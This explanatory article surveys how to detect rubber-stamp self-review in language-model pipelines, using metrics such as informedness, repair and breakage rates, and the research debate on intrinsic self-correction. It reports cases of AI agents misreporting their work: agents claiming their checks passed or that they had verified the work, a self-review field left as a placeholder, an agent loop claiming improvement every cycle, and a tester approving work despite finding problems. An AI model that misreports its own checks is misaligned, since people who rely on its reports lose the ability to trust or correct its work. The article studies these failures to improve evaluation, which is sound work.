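# Detecting rubber-stamp self-review in language model pipelines

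## What self-review is and when it counts as a rubber stamp

Language models make mistakes, so many systems built on them include self-review, a step in which the model checks its own output before anyone uses it. The model rereads its original output (the draft), then approves or rejects it (a verdict), describes what is wrong with it (a critique), rewrites it, or does some combination of these.

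Self-review is a rubber stamp when it approves nearly everything, so that its approval carries almost no information about whether the draft is right. Self-review is appealing because checking an answer often looks easier than finding one. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who struggles to solve an equation but can still substitute a proposed solution back into it and see whether it holds. The paper contrasts this with a model checking its answer about a medical image, which has to find the same feature in the same image again. That check may amount to a second attempt at the question with a plausible answer already in view, and such a review can become a rubber stamp.

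### Forms of self-review

Afoud and Wu (2026) note in *VReAct* that writers on AI agents use "verification" to mean any of self-critique, confidence estimates, reranking of candidate answers, and formal proof. It therefore helps to classify each step by what it produces.

The simplest form of self-review produces only a verdict. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) describes a critic as a function that takes a task and an output and returns feedback, which can be as little as a single bit, good or bad. Jin and colleagues study this form with a model that answers a question about a medical image. The same model, in a fresh context, then receives the image, the question and the answer, and labels the answer correct or incorrect. The rest of the pipeline determines what happens after a rejection.

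Critique and revision go further by asking for an improved answer. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response. Some systems skip the written feedback and ask directly for a better version. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic puzzles and word games, but adds an explicit critique for harder reasoning questions. Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own harmful answers, also uses critique and revision. Self-Refine and Reflexion repeat the cycle until the reviewer approves or they reach a fixed limit on rounds.

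Reasoning models can review their work without a separate step. They write a long chain of thought before giving a final answer, and they often reach a candidate answer partway through and continue. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) treats everything after the first candidate answer as reflection, which allows a comparison between the first answer and the last.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop and acts through tools such as a command line. It can test its work by running the code it has just written and reading the result, which gives it information from outside the model. Intrinsic self-correction is self-review without any outside help, such as test results, a search engine or a right answer to compare with. If a model corrects its work using a test suite, that is not evidence that it can find its own errors by rereading.

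### One draft, three jobs

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a successful review with a small programming job. An agent has to write a script that waits for a database to start by trying its address once a second. When the database answers, the script should print a message and run a given command. The agent's draft includes its own code to split the address into host, port and database name.

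Before finishing, the agent tries an address that includes the port. The database program returns an error because no database called "db:5432" exists. The agent works out that its code treated the host and port as the database's name. It replaces its own parsing code with an existing database library and reruns the retry loop and the final command. Both work, and the agent declares the task complete.

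The review there detected an error, diagnosed it, and repaired it, and any of these steps could have failed. A syntax check alone would have missed the error because the script's syntax was valid. An agent that misdiagnosed the error as a database problem would have tried to fix a working database. An agent with the right diagnosis could still have written another faulty parser.

*MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science problems, reports all three failures. When models reviewed a wrong answer and it stayed wrong, they had repeated the same answer in 56.1% of cases, moved to a different wrong answer in 28.1%, and misidentified the problem in 9.8%. When review turned a right answer into a wrong one, the cause in 69.6% of cases was a critique that found a nonexistent fault.

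A model can fail to correct most of its errors even when told about them. In an experiment in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that was told its previous answer was wrong succeeded on 16.9% of its retries, and on 19.9% when a detector also marked the suspect words. Detection therefore cannot be the only difficulty, though Kamoi regards it as the bottleneck, according to Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*.

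Repair can also happen without detection. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models arithmetic word problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 27% of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% but corrected 29%. These figures are no guide to current models. Li's explanation for Haiku's result is that a model asked to check its work may solve the problem again and sometimes reach a different, correct answer. An improvement after review is therefore weak evidence that the model found an error.

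### Drafts and verdicts

Measuring detection requires knowing whether each draft was right and what the reviewer decided about it. Suppose a model writes 100 drafts, 40 of which are wrong, and then reviews them all.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft is wrong | Detected error: 28 | False approval: 12 | 40 |
| Draft is right | False alarm: 6 | Correct approval: 54 | 60 |

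The error rate of the drafts is 40%. The other basic rates each come from a single row:

- The error detection rate is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer flags, here 28/40, or 70%.
- The false approval rate is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer approves, here 12/40, or 30%. It is always one minus the error detection rate.
- The false alarm rate is the share of right drafts that the reviewer flags as wrong, here 6/60, or 10%.

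Informedness, also known as Youden's J, is the error detection rate minus the false alarm rate, here 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and a reviewer whose verdict does not depend on correctness scores 0. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends informedness, or its rescaled equivalent, balanced accuracy, for choosing between models that act as judges.

Anyone who uses the approved drafts will also want to know how much better they are than the unreviewed ones. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this verifier gain, which is the share of approved drafts that are right minus the share of all drafts that are right. In the example, the reviewer approves 66 drafts, and 54 of them (82%) are right. Before review, 60% of drafts were right, so the gain is 22 percentage points.

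Verifier gain depends on how many of the drafts are wrong. The same reviewer, which rejects 70% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones, still has an informedness of 0.60 if only 5% of the drafts are wrong. But the share of right answers then rises only from 95% of all drafts to about 98.3% of accepted ones, a gain of about 3 points. A low gain can therefore mean that the reviewer is poor or that the drafts were already good.

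Papers differ on what counts as a false positive. Lu and colleagues, like Jin and colleagues, treat "correct" as the positive result, so their false positive is a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. In *MARQ* (2026), which evaluates a tool for checking engineering requirements, a false positive is a sound requirement that the tool flags. *ACT as Human* (2025), on models that label data, also counts wrongly flagged items. A false positive rate of 5% therefore means that the reviewer accepts 5% of wrong drafts under the first convention, but rejects 5% of good drafts under the second. Informedness avoids this confusion because, as Collot and colleagues point out, it keeps its value when the two labels are swapped.

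Two counting choices can make a reviewer look better than it is. The first is how to treat checks that crash or time out. Luo and colleagues report these cases separately, whereas a pipeline that lets them through has in effect approved them. The second is whether to credit a reviewer that rejects a flawed answer for the wrong reason. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether models notice that an answer cites a technical standard that a newer one has replaced. They credited a catch only if the model named the cited document and gave its replacement as the reason. A model that rejects the answer over an imaginary flaw in its content has not found the error, but counting only verdicts would credit it with a catch.

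### Before and after

When the review step also rewrites the draft, the effect of the rewrite matters as well as the verdict. The second table leaves out the verdicts and compares correctness before and after review. Its figures are real results that Stav and colleagues obtained from Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks.

| | Right after review | Wrong after review |
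|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | Repair: 12.75% | Still wrong: 52.25% |
| Right before review | Still right: 21.75% | Breakage: 13.25% |

A review makes a repair when it corrects a wrong draft and a breakage when it makes a correct draft wrong. Here the review changed the correctness of 26% of the answers, but the repairs and breakages almost cancelled out. Accuracy fell only from 35% to 34.5%, so accuracy alone would make it look as if the review had done nothing.

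One can also express repairs as a share of the wrong drafts and breakages as a share of the right ones. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) calls these the correction rate and the misjudgment rate. If e is the error rate of the drafts, r the repair rate and b the breakage rate, then

change in accuracy = e × r − (1 − e) × b.

Review helps only if e is greater than b / (r + b). On the same benchmark, a method in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers its own fact-checking questions had an overall r of 40.8% and b of 7.5%. If those rates held steady, the method would do net harm when fewer than about 15.5% of the drafts were wrong.

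The revision rate, the share of drafts that the review step changes, has to be counted separately because the table above cannot show every revision. Kang and colleagues split the "still wrong" cases into those where the model repeats its wrong answer and those where it switches to another wrong answer. The table cannot show that switch, or a change in the wording of a right answer, though both are revisions.

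### Three kinds of review that look alike

A reviewer with a high approval rate is not necessarily a rubber stamp. Suppose 98 drafts in 100 are right. One reviewer catches both errors and approves the rest. Another misses both errors and rejects two good drafts. Each approves 98%, but the first has an informedness of 1 and the second scores slightly below 0. A third reviewer, which approves all 100 without reading them, is still correct 98% of the time. Approval rates and plain accuracy are therefore close to useless for identifying a rubber stamp. Identifying one requires a sample that includes wrong drafts, to see how the reviewer treats them.

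A reviewer that always approves flags no wrong drafts and no right ones, so its informedness is 0 − 0 = 0. A reviewer that rejects 30% of drafts at random flags 30% of the wrong drafts and 30% of the right ones, so its informedness is also 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. Of the 100 drafts in the first table, it would on average approve 28 wrong and 42 right, which leaves the approved pile 60% right, the same as before review. This reviewer looks diligent and isn't a rubber stamp in the strict sense, since it rejects many drafts, but it is as uninformative as the one that always approves.

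In practice, a model reviewer may accept all work or reject all of it, regardless of quality. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent made a change in each of 54 cycles and judged whether the change was an improvement. It claimed an improvement every time, although measured results stayed flat or fell in 56% of the cycles. *RAILS* (2026) describes models that decide whether to accept work based on the worker's own report. Some rejected all the defective work, but they also rejected all the matching sound work. The reports on good and bad work read alike, so a reviewer that saw only the reports could not tell them apart. Zero informedness may therefore reflect missing evidence as much as leniency.

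Busy editing is a different failure, in which the review step changes a great deal without improving the answer. In the word game Codenames, a player gives one-word clues to a set of target words. Stav and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked to reconsider, changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Communications of the ACM reports a milder version from other research, in which revised text often read better but the quality of the answer stayed the same. A check that only counts edits would not flag either case as rubber-stamping.

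The written critique can also make a poor review look good. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes using Claude to test applications that another Claude agent had built. In early runs, the tester found legitimate problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work.

### What an empty check costs

Self-review takes extra computation. In the models that Kang and colleagues studied, reflection after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the generated text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) describes a coding agent that audited its own patches up to three times. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code, even though the agent solved only 184 of 500 tasks. Even a competent reviewer may not be worth the computation if there are few errors to find. Anthropic's testing agent became "unnecessary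 overhead" on tasks that a newer model handled well alone, but it still helped on harder ones.

False assurance is the more serious harm because it affects people who never see the review. People who are told that work has passed its checks have a reason to look at it less closely. In *GameSWE* (2026), coding agents modified video games without being able to run them, and in at least 31% of the failed attempts, the agent's final message said that its checks had passed or that it had verified the work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a starker case, in which a research agent delivered a report with no limitations section, and the self-review field in its separate decision log still contained the placeholder "To be filled in Stage F". An automated pipeline that checks only whether the review field contains text would have accepted that placeholder.

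A later software step that takes the verdict as input can go wrong in the same way. Jin and colleagues ran their medical-image models through five rounds of answering and self-review, feeding each verdict into the next attempt. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong, but approved, after the last round. The loop corrected at most 5.9% of them.

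## Three views of whether self-review works

People disagree about whether the failures described so far show that self-review is a bad idea or only that it has been done badly. Sceptics argue that a model gains little from rereading its own draft unless it receives new information. Optimists reply that models can correct themselves with the right instructions, training or tools. A third group thinks models can be good reviewers but wants the reviewer to be separate from the author.

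### The sceptics' case

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, why a model that can recognise and correct its error didn't give the right answer in the first place. In intrinsic self-correction, the model reviews its answer with no new information.

Their explanation is that a well-trained model's first answer to a carefully written prompt should already be about the best it can give to that prompt. The request to review is a second prompt, and the model's next answer responds to the question, the draft and the request together. If the request contains nothing that helps with the question, there is no reason to expect a better answer, and the extra text may even lead the model away from the good answer it had.

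Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, give an example of this, although they draw a different conclusion from it. A model answering a multiple-choice question about where one can find a snake in tall grass correctly chose "field". When prompted to find problems with its answer, it observed that snakes also live in forests and near water, which is true but irrelevant. When then prompted for an improved answer, it switched to "tropical forest".

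The sceptics need to explain why earlier researchers reported success. Huang and colleagues point out that some experiments used the right answers to decide when to stop reviewing. The model then cannot spoil a right draft, and each request to continue reveals that its last answer was wrong, which is a large hint on a multiple-choice question. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, note that even a very simple program could exploit this hint. With five options, a program that never repeats an answer needs at most four corrections.

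In other experiments, the reviewer had instructions that the author lacked. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) asked models to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not make clear that the text had to include all of them. The review step then asked for the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues reran the experiment with the original prompts, review raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full instruction into the first prompt, the drafts covered 81.8%, and review lowered this to 75.1%. Much of the apparent self-correction had come from an instruction that belonged in the first prompt.

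The sceptics also object to the usual comparison between a reviewed answer and a single unreviewed one. Review takes extra model calls, which could instead produce several independent answers for a majority vote. Huang and colleagues therefore ask for a baseline that uses the same amount of computation without review.

Their claim is only about reasoning. They accept that review may help with style or safety, because a model can often tell that a response is inappropriate even when it cannot find a flaw in its own logic. They also recommend using outside feedback wherever it exists.

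### Is checking easier than producing?

A natural reply to Huang's question is that checking an answer is easier than finding one, an idea computer scientists have made precise. In graph colouring, for example, the task is to colour a set of points so that no two linked points share a colour. Finding such a colouring may take a long search, but checking one only requires looking at each link once. If checking is also easier for models, a model that failed to find the answer could still notice that its draft was wrong.

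Stechly and colleagues reply that this argument is about algorithms, and that a language model may not be running one. They think the model is better described as doing approximate retrieval, which means producing text that resembles what it has seen. If so, the amount of computation a problem requires has little to do with how well the model handles it. The model would produce its verdicts the same way, so there would be no special reason to expect them to be right. They would use the model to generate ideas and leave the verdict to a sound verifier, such as a short program that checks every link in the graph.

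Their results with GPT-4 support the argument in one task and complicate it in another. In graph colouring, GPT-4 flagged 93.5% of wrong solutions but also 95.8% of right ones, so its informedness was slightly below zero even though colourings are easy to check. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, GPT-4 solved only 5 of 100 puzzles at the first attempt, but its checks were still informative. It flagged about 90% of wrong solutions and only 21% of right ones, an informedness of about 0.69.

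Checking an answer is easier than producing one for some tasks but not others. Kamoi and colleagues take a similar view in their survey. They think it is easier for tasks with exceptionally easy checks, such as listing politicians born in New York, where a model can take each name and ask separately where that person was born. Many real tasks are harder to split into separate checks.

### Self-correction under the right conditions

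The optimistic case began with two proposals from 2023. Madaan and colleagues compare self-review to the way people write. Someone might begin an email with "Send me the data ASAP", notice that it sounds rude, and soften it. In their method, Self-Refine, a single model uses three prompts to write a draft, give feedback on it, and revise it with the earlier drafts and feedback included in the prompt. Their experiments ran this cycle for at most four rounds.

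The feedback has to identify a specific problem and propose a change the model can make. In one example from Madaan and colleagues, a program adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback identifies the loop as the cause of the slowness and recommends the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the revision uses. They think review helps most when a task has many requirements, because a first draft is likely to miss some of them.

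Self-Refine raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, but by at most 0.2 points in maths. ChatGPT's feedback on the maths problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about a quarter of its first answers were wrong. It must have approved at least three-quarters of those wrong answers, a clear early example of rubber-stamping. Madaan and colleagues blame the difficulty of spotting a small error in an argument that reads well. The gain in maths rose to more than 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

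*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) focuses on learning from a failed attempt. The agent tries a task and receives a signal of success or failure. After a failure, it writes a short note on what went wrong and reads the note before trying again. In one example, an agent in a simulated house had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug but failed to use the lamp. It then wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first, and recorded which desk the lamp was on. On the second attempt, it went straight to that desk and succeeded.

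Reflexion's feedback signal can come from the environment, from fixed rules, from the model's own judgement, or from tests that the model writes and runs. Shinn and colleagues acknowledged that the method depends on how well the model evaluates itself, and expected it to improve as models did. On 50 hard programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% without Reflexion, 68% with it, and 52% when it had to reflect without running tests. Each difference from the 60% baseline is only four problems, but the drop is what a sceptic would expect, because without the tests the agent could not tell whether its program was right and made harmful edits.

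#### Neutral prompts and zero temperature

In answer to Huang's question, Liu and colleagues argue that a model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though it has the knowledge to give the right one. Review makes it reason further before it commits to a final answer, much as a request to think step by step does. In their view, earlier experiments hid this ability in two ways.

The first was the wording of the prompt. An instruction to "find problems" implies that problems exist, and a model that follows instructions will produce some. If it then changes answers more or less at random, and most of them were right, it will spoil more answers than it fixes. Liu and colleagues prefer to ask whether the response gives the most appropriate answer. With that wording, the model in their example kept its answer that the snake was in the field.

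The second was temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a reviewer would approve a draft with probability α. At temperature T, Liu and colleagues give the probability as

α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T)).

If α is 0.7, the reviewer approves in 70% of runs at a temperature of 1 and in about 84% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, it approves every time. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the reviewer less likely to depart by chance from the verdict it favors. It doesn't correct a reviewer that favors the wrong verdict, which will be wrong every time as the temperature approaches zero.

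Liu and colleagues also expect the order of the reviewer's output to matter. A model that reasons first can base its verdict on those reasons, whereas reasons given after the verdict depend on it and may merely defend it.

Huang and colleagues had already tried something close to these conditions. They ran GPT-4 Turbo at temperature zero, with a prompt to assume the answer could be either correct or incorrect, and its accuracy still fell slightly. Liu and colleagues argue that even the words "correct" and "incorrect" can sway a model, and their preferred prompts leave both out. With those prompts, four models improved by an average of 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points across several benchmarks. These gains count against the claim that review must do harm, but they are too small to be more than weak evidence that the models were finding many of their errors, since a reviewer that approved everything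 would do no harm either.

#### Rules, training and tools

A stronger counterargument comes from tasks with explicit rules. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) studies planning problems such as Blocksworld, where a model has to rearrange blocks into a required order. The review prompt contains the rules for every action. The model checks each move in its plan against these rules and writes down where the blocks are afterwards. If it finds a mistake, it plans again with the failed plan and the critique included in the prompt.

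With this method, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, improved from 49.8% to 89.3% on one set of Blocksworld problems without an outside verifier. Bohnet and colleagues do not think this contradicts Huang's results, because ordinary reasoning problems rarely come with a complete list of permitted steps. Blocksworld was also the only one of Stechly's tasks in which GPT-4's self-review helped. But the model might have planned better from the start if its first prompt had required the same careful tracking of the blocks.

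Training could also give models a self-review ability that prompts fail to bring out. Kamoi and colleagues report that models can learn to give feedback and act on it, although many of the successful methods used more than 100,000 training examples. Later work, including SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. If such training works, the failures of models without it come from how their developers made them rather than from a limit on self-review itself.

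The simplest answer to Huang's question is that tools can give the model new information. For example, a program can crash in a way that its author did not foresee. The model could not have used the error message in its first draft because there was no program to run yet. The optimists and the sceptics agree on this point.

### The case for a separate reviewer

Prithvi Rajasekaran, whom InfoQ (2026) identifies as an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs, writes from experience in a post for Anthropic that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. The tendency was strongest in design, where no test can settle whether a page looks good. He recommends having one agent do the work and another evaluate it.

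One argument for separating the reviewer from the author is that a model judging its own output still carries the assumptions that led to the error. For this reason, the system in *Procedura* (2026), which builds 3D models by writing code, uses the same underlying model as author and critic but runs the critic as a separate call with its own instructions and context. The critic sees pictures of the finished object but not the author's reasoning.

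Writing systems also limit what the reviewer sees. In *CoWriter* (2026), the reviewer reads the document and a statement of its goals, but not the conversation in which the user and the system wrote it. This should make it harder for the reviewer to fill gaps in the text with information from that conversation. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) goes further and withholds the author's source material from the critic, so the critic cannot use the sources to justify accepting an unclear passage.

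However, a critic without the sources cannot tell whether the draft misreports them, so *CoWriter* lets its reviewer look up relevant passages. The reviewers in *RAILS* that saw only a worker's report had the same problem. A good separate reviewer needs the evidence without the author's justifications, but the two are not always easy to tell apart.

A fresh context also leaves shared errors in place. If a model wrongly treats an old safety standard as current, a second copy will probably do the same. This is the argument for using a different model, which may have different gaps in its knowledge. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) lists three responses to Huang's findings: a different prompt for the same model, a different model, and a tool such as a test suite. Only the last two add anything from outside the original model. The first is still intrinsic self-correction,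 so it works only if the original context caused the problem.

Rajasekaran does not claim that separating the evaluator from the author is enough. His separate evaluator was still generous towards text and code from other models, but he found that making a standalone evaluator sceptical is much easier than making an author critical of its own work. He read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts he disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions, repeating this for several rounds before he found its grading reasonable. The evaluator also had detailed criteria and could click through the running application. The finished applications were much better than those of an agent working alone, but separation was only one of several possible reasons.

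### Sorting the results by source of feedback

Some of these disagreements disappear once we know where the feedback in each study came from. Kamoi and colleagues sort studies by the source of feedback, and also ask whether the first draft was as good as the system could have made it with the resources available. If the draft was needlessly weak, improving it is little evidence that the model can correct its best work.

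| Source of feedback | Conclusion of the survey | What a fair test requires |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, through prompts | No reliable success in general tasks, but some where the answer is easy to check in parts | Equally good instructions for the first draft |
| Tools or outside knowledge | Works when the feedback is reliable | The same help for the author, where it could have used it |
| Training | Works with large amounts of training data | Comparable training for the author |
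| The right answers | Not evidence of self-correction | Removing the answers, since real users do not have them |

Differences in feedback and instructions account for much of the apparent conflict between Huang's results and the two 2023 proposals. Reflexion's programming agents ran tests, and its question-answering agents learned from the answer key whether they had failed, so neither relied on rereading alone. Several of Self-Refine's gains came from revising drafts that were generated from weak or even mistaken instructions.

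The requirement of a fair first draft affects web search and code execution differently. If a model searches the web only during review, an improvement may mean only that it should have searched before writing. But a model can't run its code until it has written it. Search-based review could still be useful if its final answers are better than those from other methods that use the same amount of compute. Kamoi and colleagues treat that as a separate question from whether a model can improve its best draft, and complain that many papers confuse the two.

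The survey mainly covers work published up to May 2024, before the replies from Liu and Bohnet. It also mostly leaves out review by a different model, because such a review cannot show that a model can improve its own drafts. The case for separation therefore needs other evidence.

### Where the views part

Nobody in this debate denies that reliable outside feedback helps. The remaining disagreements are about questions that experiments can answer:

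- How often does review change a draft, and do the repairs outnumber the breakages? Huang and colleagues expect a second prompt to spoil good answers, while Liu and colleagues blame loaded wording and chance.
- Can models tell their own errors from correct work? If they cannot, a neutral prompt will at best stop them from doing damage.
- When a draft improves, is the critique responsible? Madaan and Shinn credit specific written feedback. Stechly and colleagues think that most of the benefit in their tasks came from making enough guesses and having a sound verifier choose among them.
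- Do models go easier on work because it appears to be their own, a tendency known as self-attribution bias? If they are equally lenient towards everyone's work, a new context will not make them stricter.
- Can training teach a model to correct itself, or does it mainly improve the first answer?
- Do coding agents catch and fix their errors when they can run the code but must choose their own tests, and do independent critics do any better?

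## How often review changes the output, and whether it helps

A review step that changes few drafts may be a rubber stamp, or it may have had few errors to fix. Telling which requires comparing the revision rate with the error rate of the drafts. Suppose review changes 3% of all drafts. If 40% of drafts were wrong, at least 37% were wrong and went through unchanged. If only 3% were wrong, review may have fixed every error.

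Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found a clear case of rubber-stamping among 29 models with publicly available weights. OLMo-3-7B solved 533 of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Review fixed none of the 786 wrong answers and left all the correct ones intact. The model kept its answer in 869 cases and the procedure kept it by default in another 432, so about a third of the approvals came from a software rule rather than the model.

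Stav and colleagues saw a similar result in Wordle, a word-guessing game. Mistral Large changed 0.0% of its guesses on review, although its average score without review was only 0.018 out of 1.

### Two reviewers with the same revision rate

A revision rate that looks reasonable doesn't show that the review is good either. Suppose two reviewers each check the same 1,000 drafts, 800 of which are right, and each changes 60.

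| | Careful reviewer | Erratic reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts changed | 60 | 60 |
| Repairs | 50 | 20 |
| Breakages | 0 | 30 |
| Changes that leave correctness as it was | 10 | 10 |
| Right after review | 850 | 790 |

Both reviewers have a revision rate of 6%, but the careful one adds 50 right answers, while the erratic one leaves 10 fewer than before. Accuracy reflects this difference but not the 20 errors that the erratic reviewer fixed. That reviewer could still be useful if someone found a way to block its bad changes.

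People seem to revise more carefully than language models. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave human annotators and five language models the same questions and the same chance to revise their answers. The people made fewer changes, and a much larger share of their changes were improvements. The models made helpful and harmful changes at similar rates. On multiple-choice maths questions, the people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while no model's accuracy moved by more than 1.4 percentage points. When the task was to guess a film reviewer's score out of ten from the text of the review, all five models became less accurate after revising.

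### What review did to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Review can lower accuracy even when the revision rate is close to the error rate. In the 2023 experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 at first solved 75.9% of the GSM8K problems and got 24.1% wrong. After two rounds of review, it had changed its answer on 25.3% of the problems and kept it on 74.7%. It had replaced more right answers with wrong ones than wrong answers with right ones, so accuracy fell to 74.7% (the match with the share of kept answers is a coincidence).

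Accuracy fell far more on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the wrong options, which often look relevant to the question. A model looking for problems with its answer can easily switch to one of these options.

GPT-4 was a stronger model and kept more of its answers, but it also lost accuracy. Its score on a sample of 200 GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) calculates how many answers GPT-4 could have fixed or broken in the first round. The number of right answers fell from 191 to 183, so GPT-4 broke eight more than it fixed. Only nine drafts were wrong to begin with, and the published accuracies fit anything from fixing none of them and breaking 8 right answers to fixing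 all nine and breaking 17.

### How the answer key produced the earlier gains

Huang and colleagues used an answer key, often called oracle labels, to decide when to stop reviewing, and reproduced the gains that earlier researchers had reported. This rule prevents breakages, so the erratic reviewer in the example would still make its 20 repairs but none of its 30 breakages. It would finish with 820 right answers instead of 790 without being any better at reviewing.

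With the answer key, GPT-4's score on the 200 maths problems rose from 191 to 195. Reitich points out that this must mean review corrected exactly four wrong answers. GPT-3.5's score on CommonsenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key, but had fallen by more than 30 points without it.

Even the 89.7% is less impressive than it looks. Each CommonsenseQA question has five options, and Huang and colleagues allowed at most two rounds of revision. The simple program that Stechly and colleagues describe, which never repeats an answer, would have fixed about half of the wrong answers in two attempts, raising the score to about 87.9%.

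### Confidence Level and Critique Score

The repair and breakage rates measure a reviewer's good and bad effects separately. The careful reviewer repairs 50 of 200 wrong drafts (25%) and breaks none of the 800 right ones. The erratic reviewer repairs 10% of the wrong drafts and breaks 3.75% of the right ones.

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses two closely related measures. The Confidence Level (CL) is the probability that a right answer stays right after review, or one minus the breakage rate. The Critique Score (CS) is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right, which is the repair rate. Despite their names, CL does not measure how sure the model is, and a model can get a high CS without writing any critique. In the main experiments, the review prompt just asked the question again.

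Accuracy after review follows directly from these two numbers. Let A be the share of drafts that are right. Of those, a fraction CL stay right. Of the remaining 1 − A, a fraction CS become right. Adding the two groups gives

next accuracy = CL × A + CS × (1 − A).

For the careful reviewer this is 1 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.85. For the erratic reviewer it is 0.9625 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.79. Both match the counts in the table.

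Setting the next accuracy equal to A gives the same break-even point as before, now as a share of right drafts:

A = CS / (1 − CL + CS).

The erratic reviewer breaks even when 0.10 / 0.1375, or 72.7%, of the drafts are already right. It lowers accuracy in the example because 80% of the drafts were right. If only 60% had been right, the same reviewer would have raised accuracy to 61.75%. The careful reviewer breaks even at 100%, so it can never lower accuracy.

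Yang and colleagues' results on GSM8K show how much models differ. The break-even points in the last column follow from their CL and CS.

| Model | Right before | Right after | CL | CS | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 91.7% | 44.9% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.2% | 60.9% | 95.9% | 5.6% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 95.9% | 99.9% | 7.5% | 99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 88% |

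DeepSeek-7B comes closest to a rubber stamp. Nearly 39% of its drafts were wrong, and review repaired about one in 18 of those. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than half of its answers were wrong, and review repaired only 1.3% of those errors. Qwen2.5-72B also rarely changed its answers, but it made so few errors that this did little harm. GPT-4 Turbo repaired a much larger share of its errors than Qwen did, but review still lowered its accuracy because its initial accuracy was above its break-even point.

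This makes review riskier as drafts improve. Reitich calculates that for review to help, the repair rate has to be more than three times the breakage rate when 75% of drafts are right, and more than 19 times the breakage rate when 95% are right. If a team adds a review step to a weak model and later upgrades the model, the step could start to lower accuracy even if both rates stay the same.

#### Prompts that trade repairs for breakages

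Prompting a model to review its answers more critically can fix more wrong answers but also spoil more right ones. Yang and colleagues tested such a prompt with Llama3-8B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Urging the model to find errors raised CS from 29.8% to 62.3% but cut CL from 86.0% to 54.6%. The model initially got 62.3% of the questions right, so by the formula above its accuracy would have fallen to about 57.5%. A prompt that encouraged confidence instead raised CL to 96.1% and lowered CS to 8.9%.

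On a yes/no question, every change either corrects a wrong answer or makes a right one wrong. Under the original prompt, the model changed 29.8% of its wrong answers and 14.0% of its right ones, a gap of about 16 points. Under the tougher prompt, it changed 62.3% and 45.4%, a gap of about 17 points. The model changed far more answers under the tougher prompt but was hardly any better at selecting the wrong ones to change.

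Zhang compared five review instructions on BoolQ with 11 models, starting from the same drafts. All five lowered average accuracy, though a neutral instruction lowered it least. Pushing the models harder to change their answers added more errors than corrections. This fits the claim by Liu and colleagues that loaded wording makes models abandon correct answers. But even the neutral instruction lowered accuracy, which suggests that neutral wording is not enough to make review worthwhile on this task.

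### Repeating the review

Many systems run the review several times. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the formula to this case by assuming that CL and CS are the same in every round. Accuracy then moves towards the break-even point as the rounds continue.

To see why, call the break-even point L and subtract it from both sides of the formula. The result is

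next accuracy − L = (CL − CS) × (A − L).

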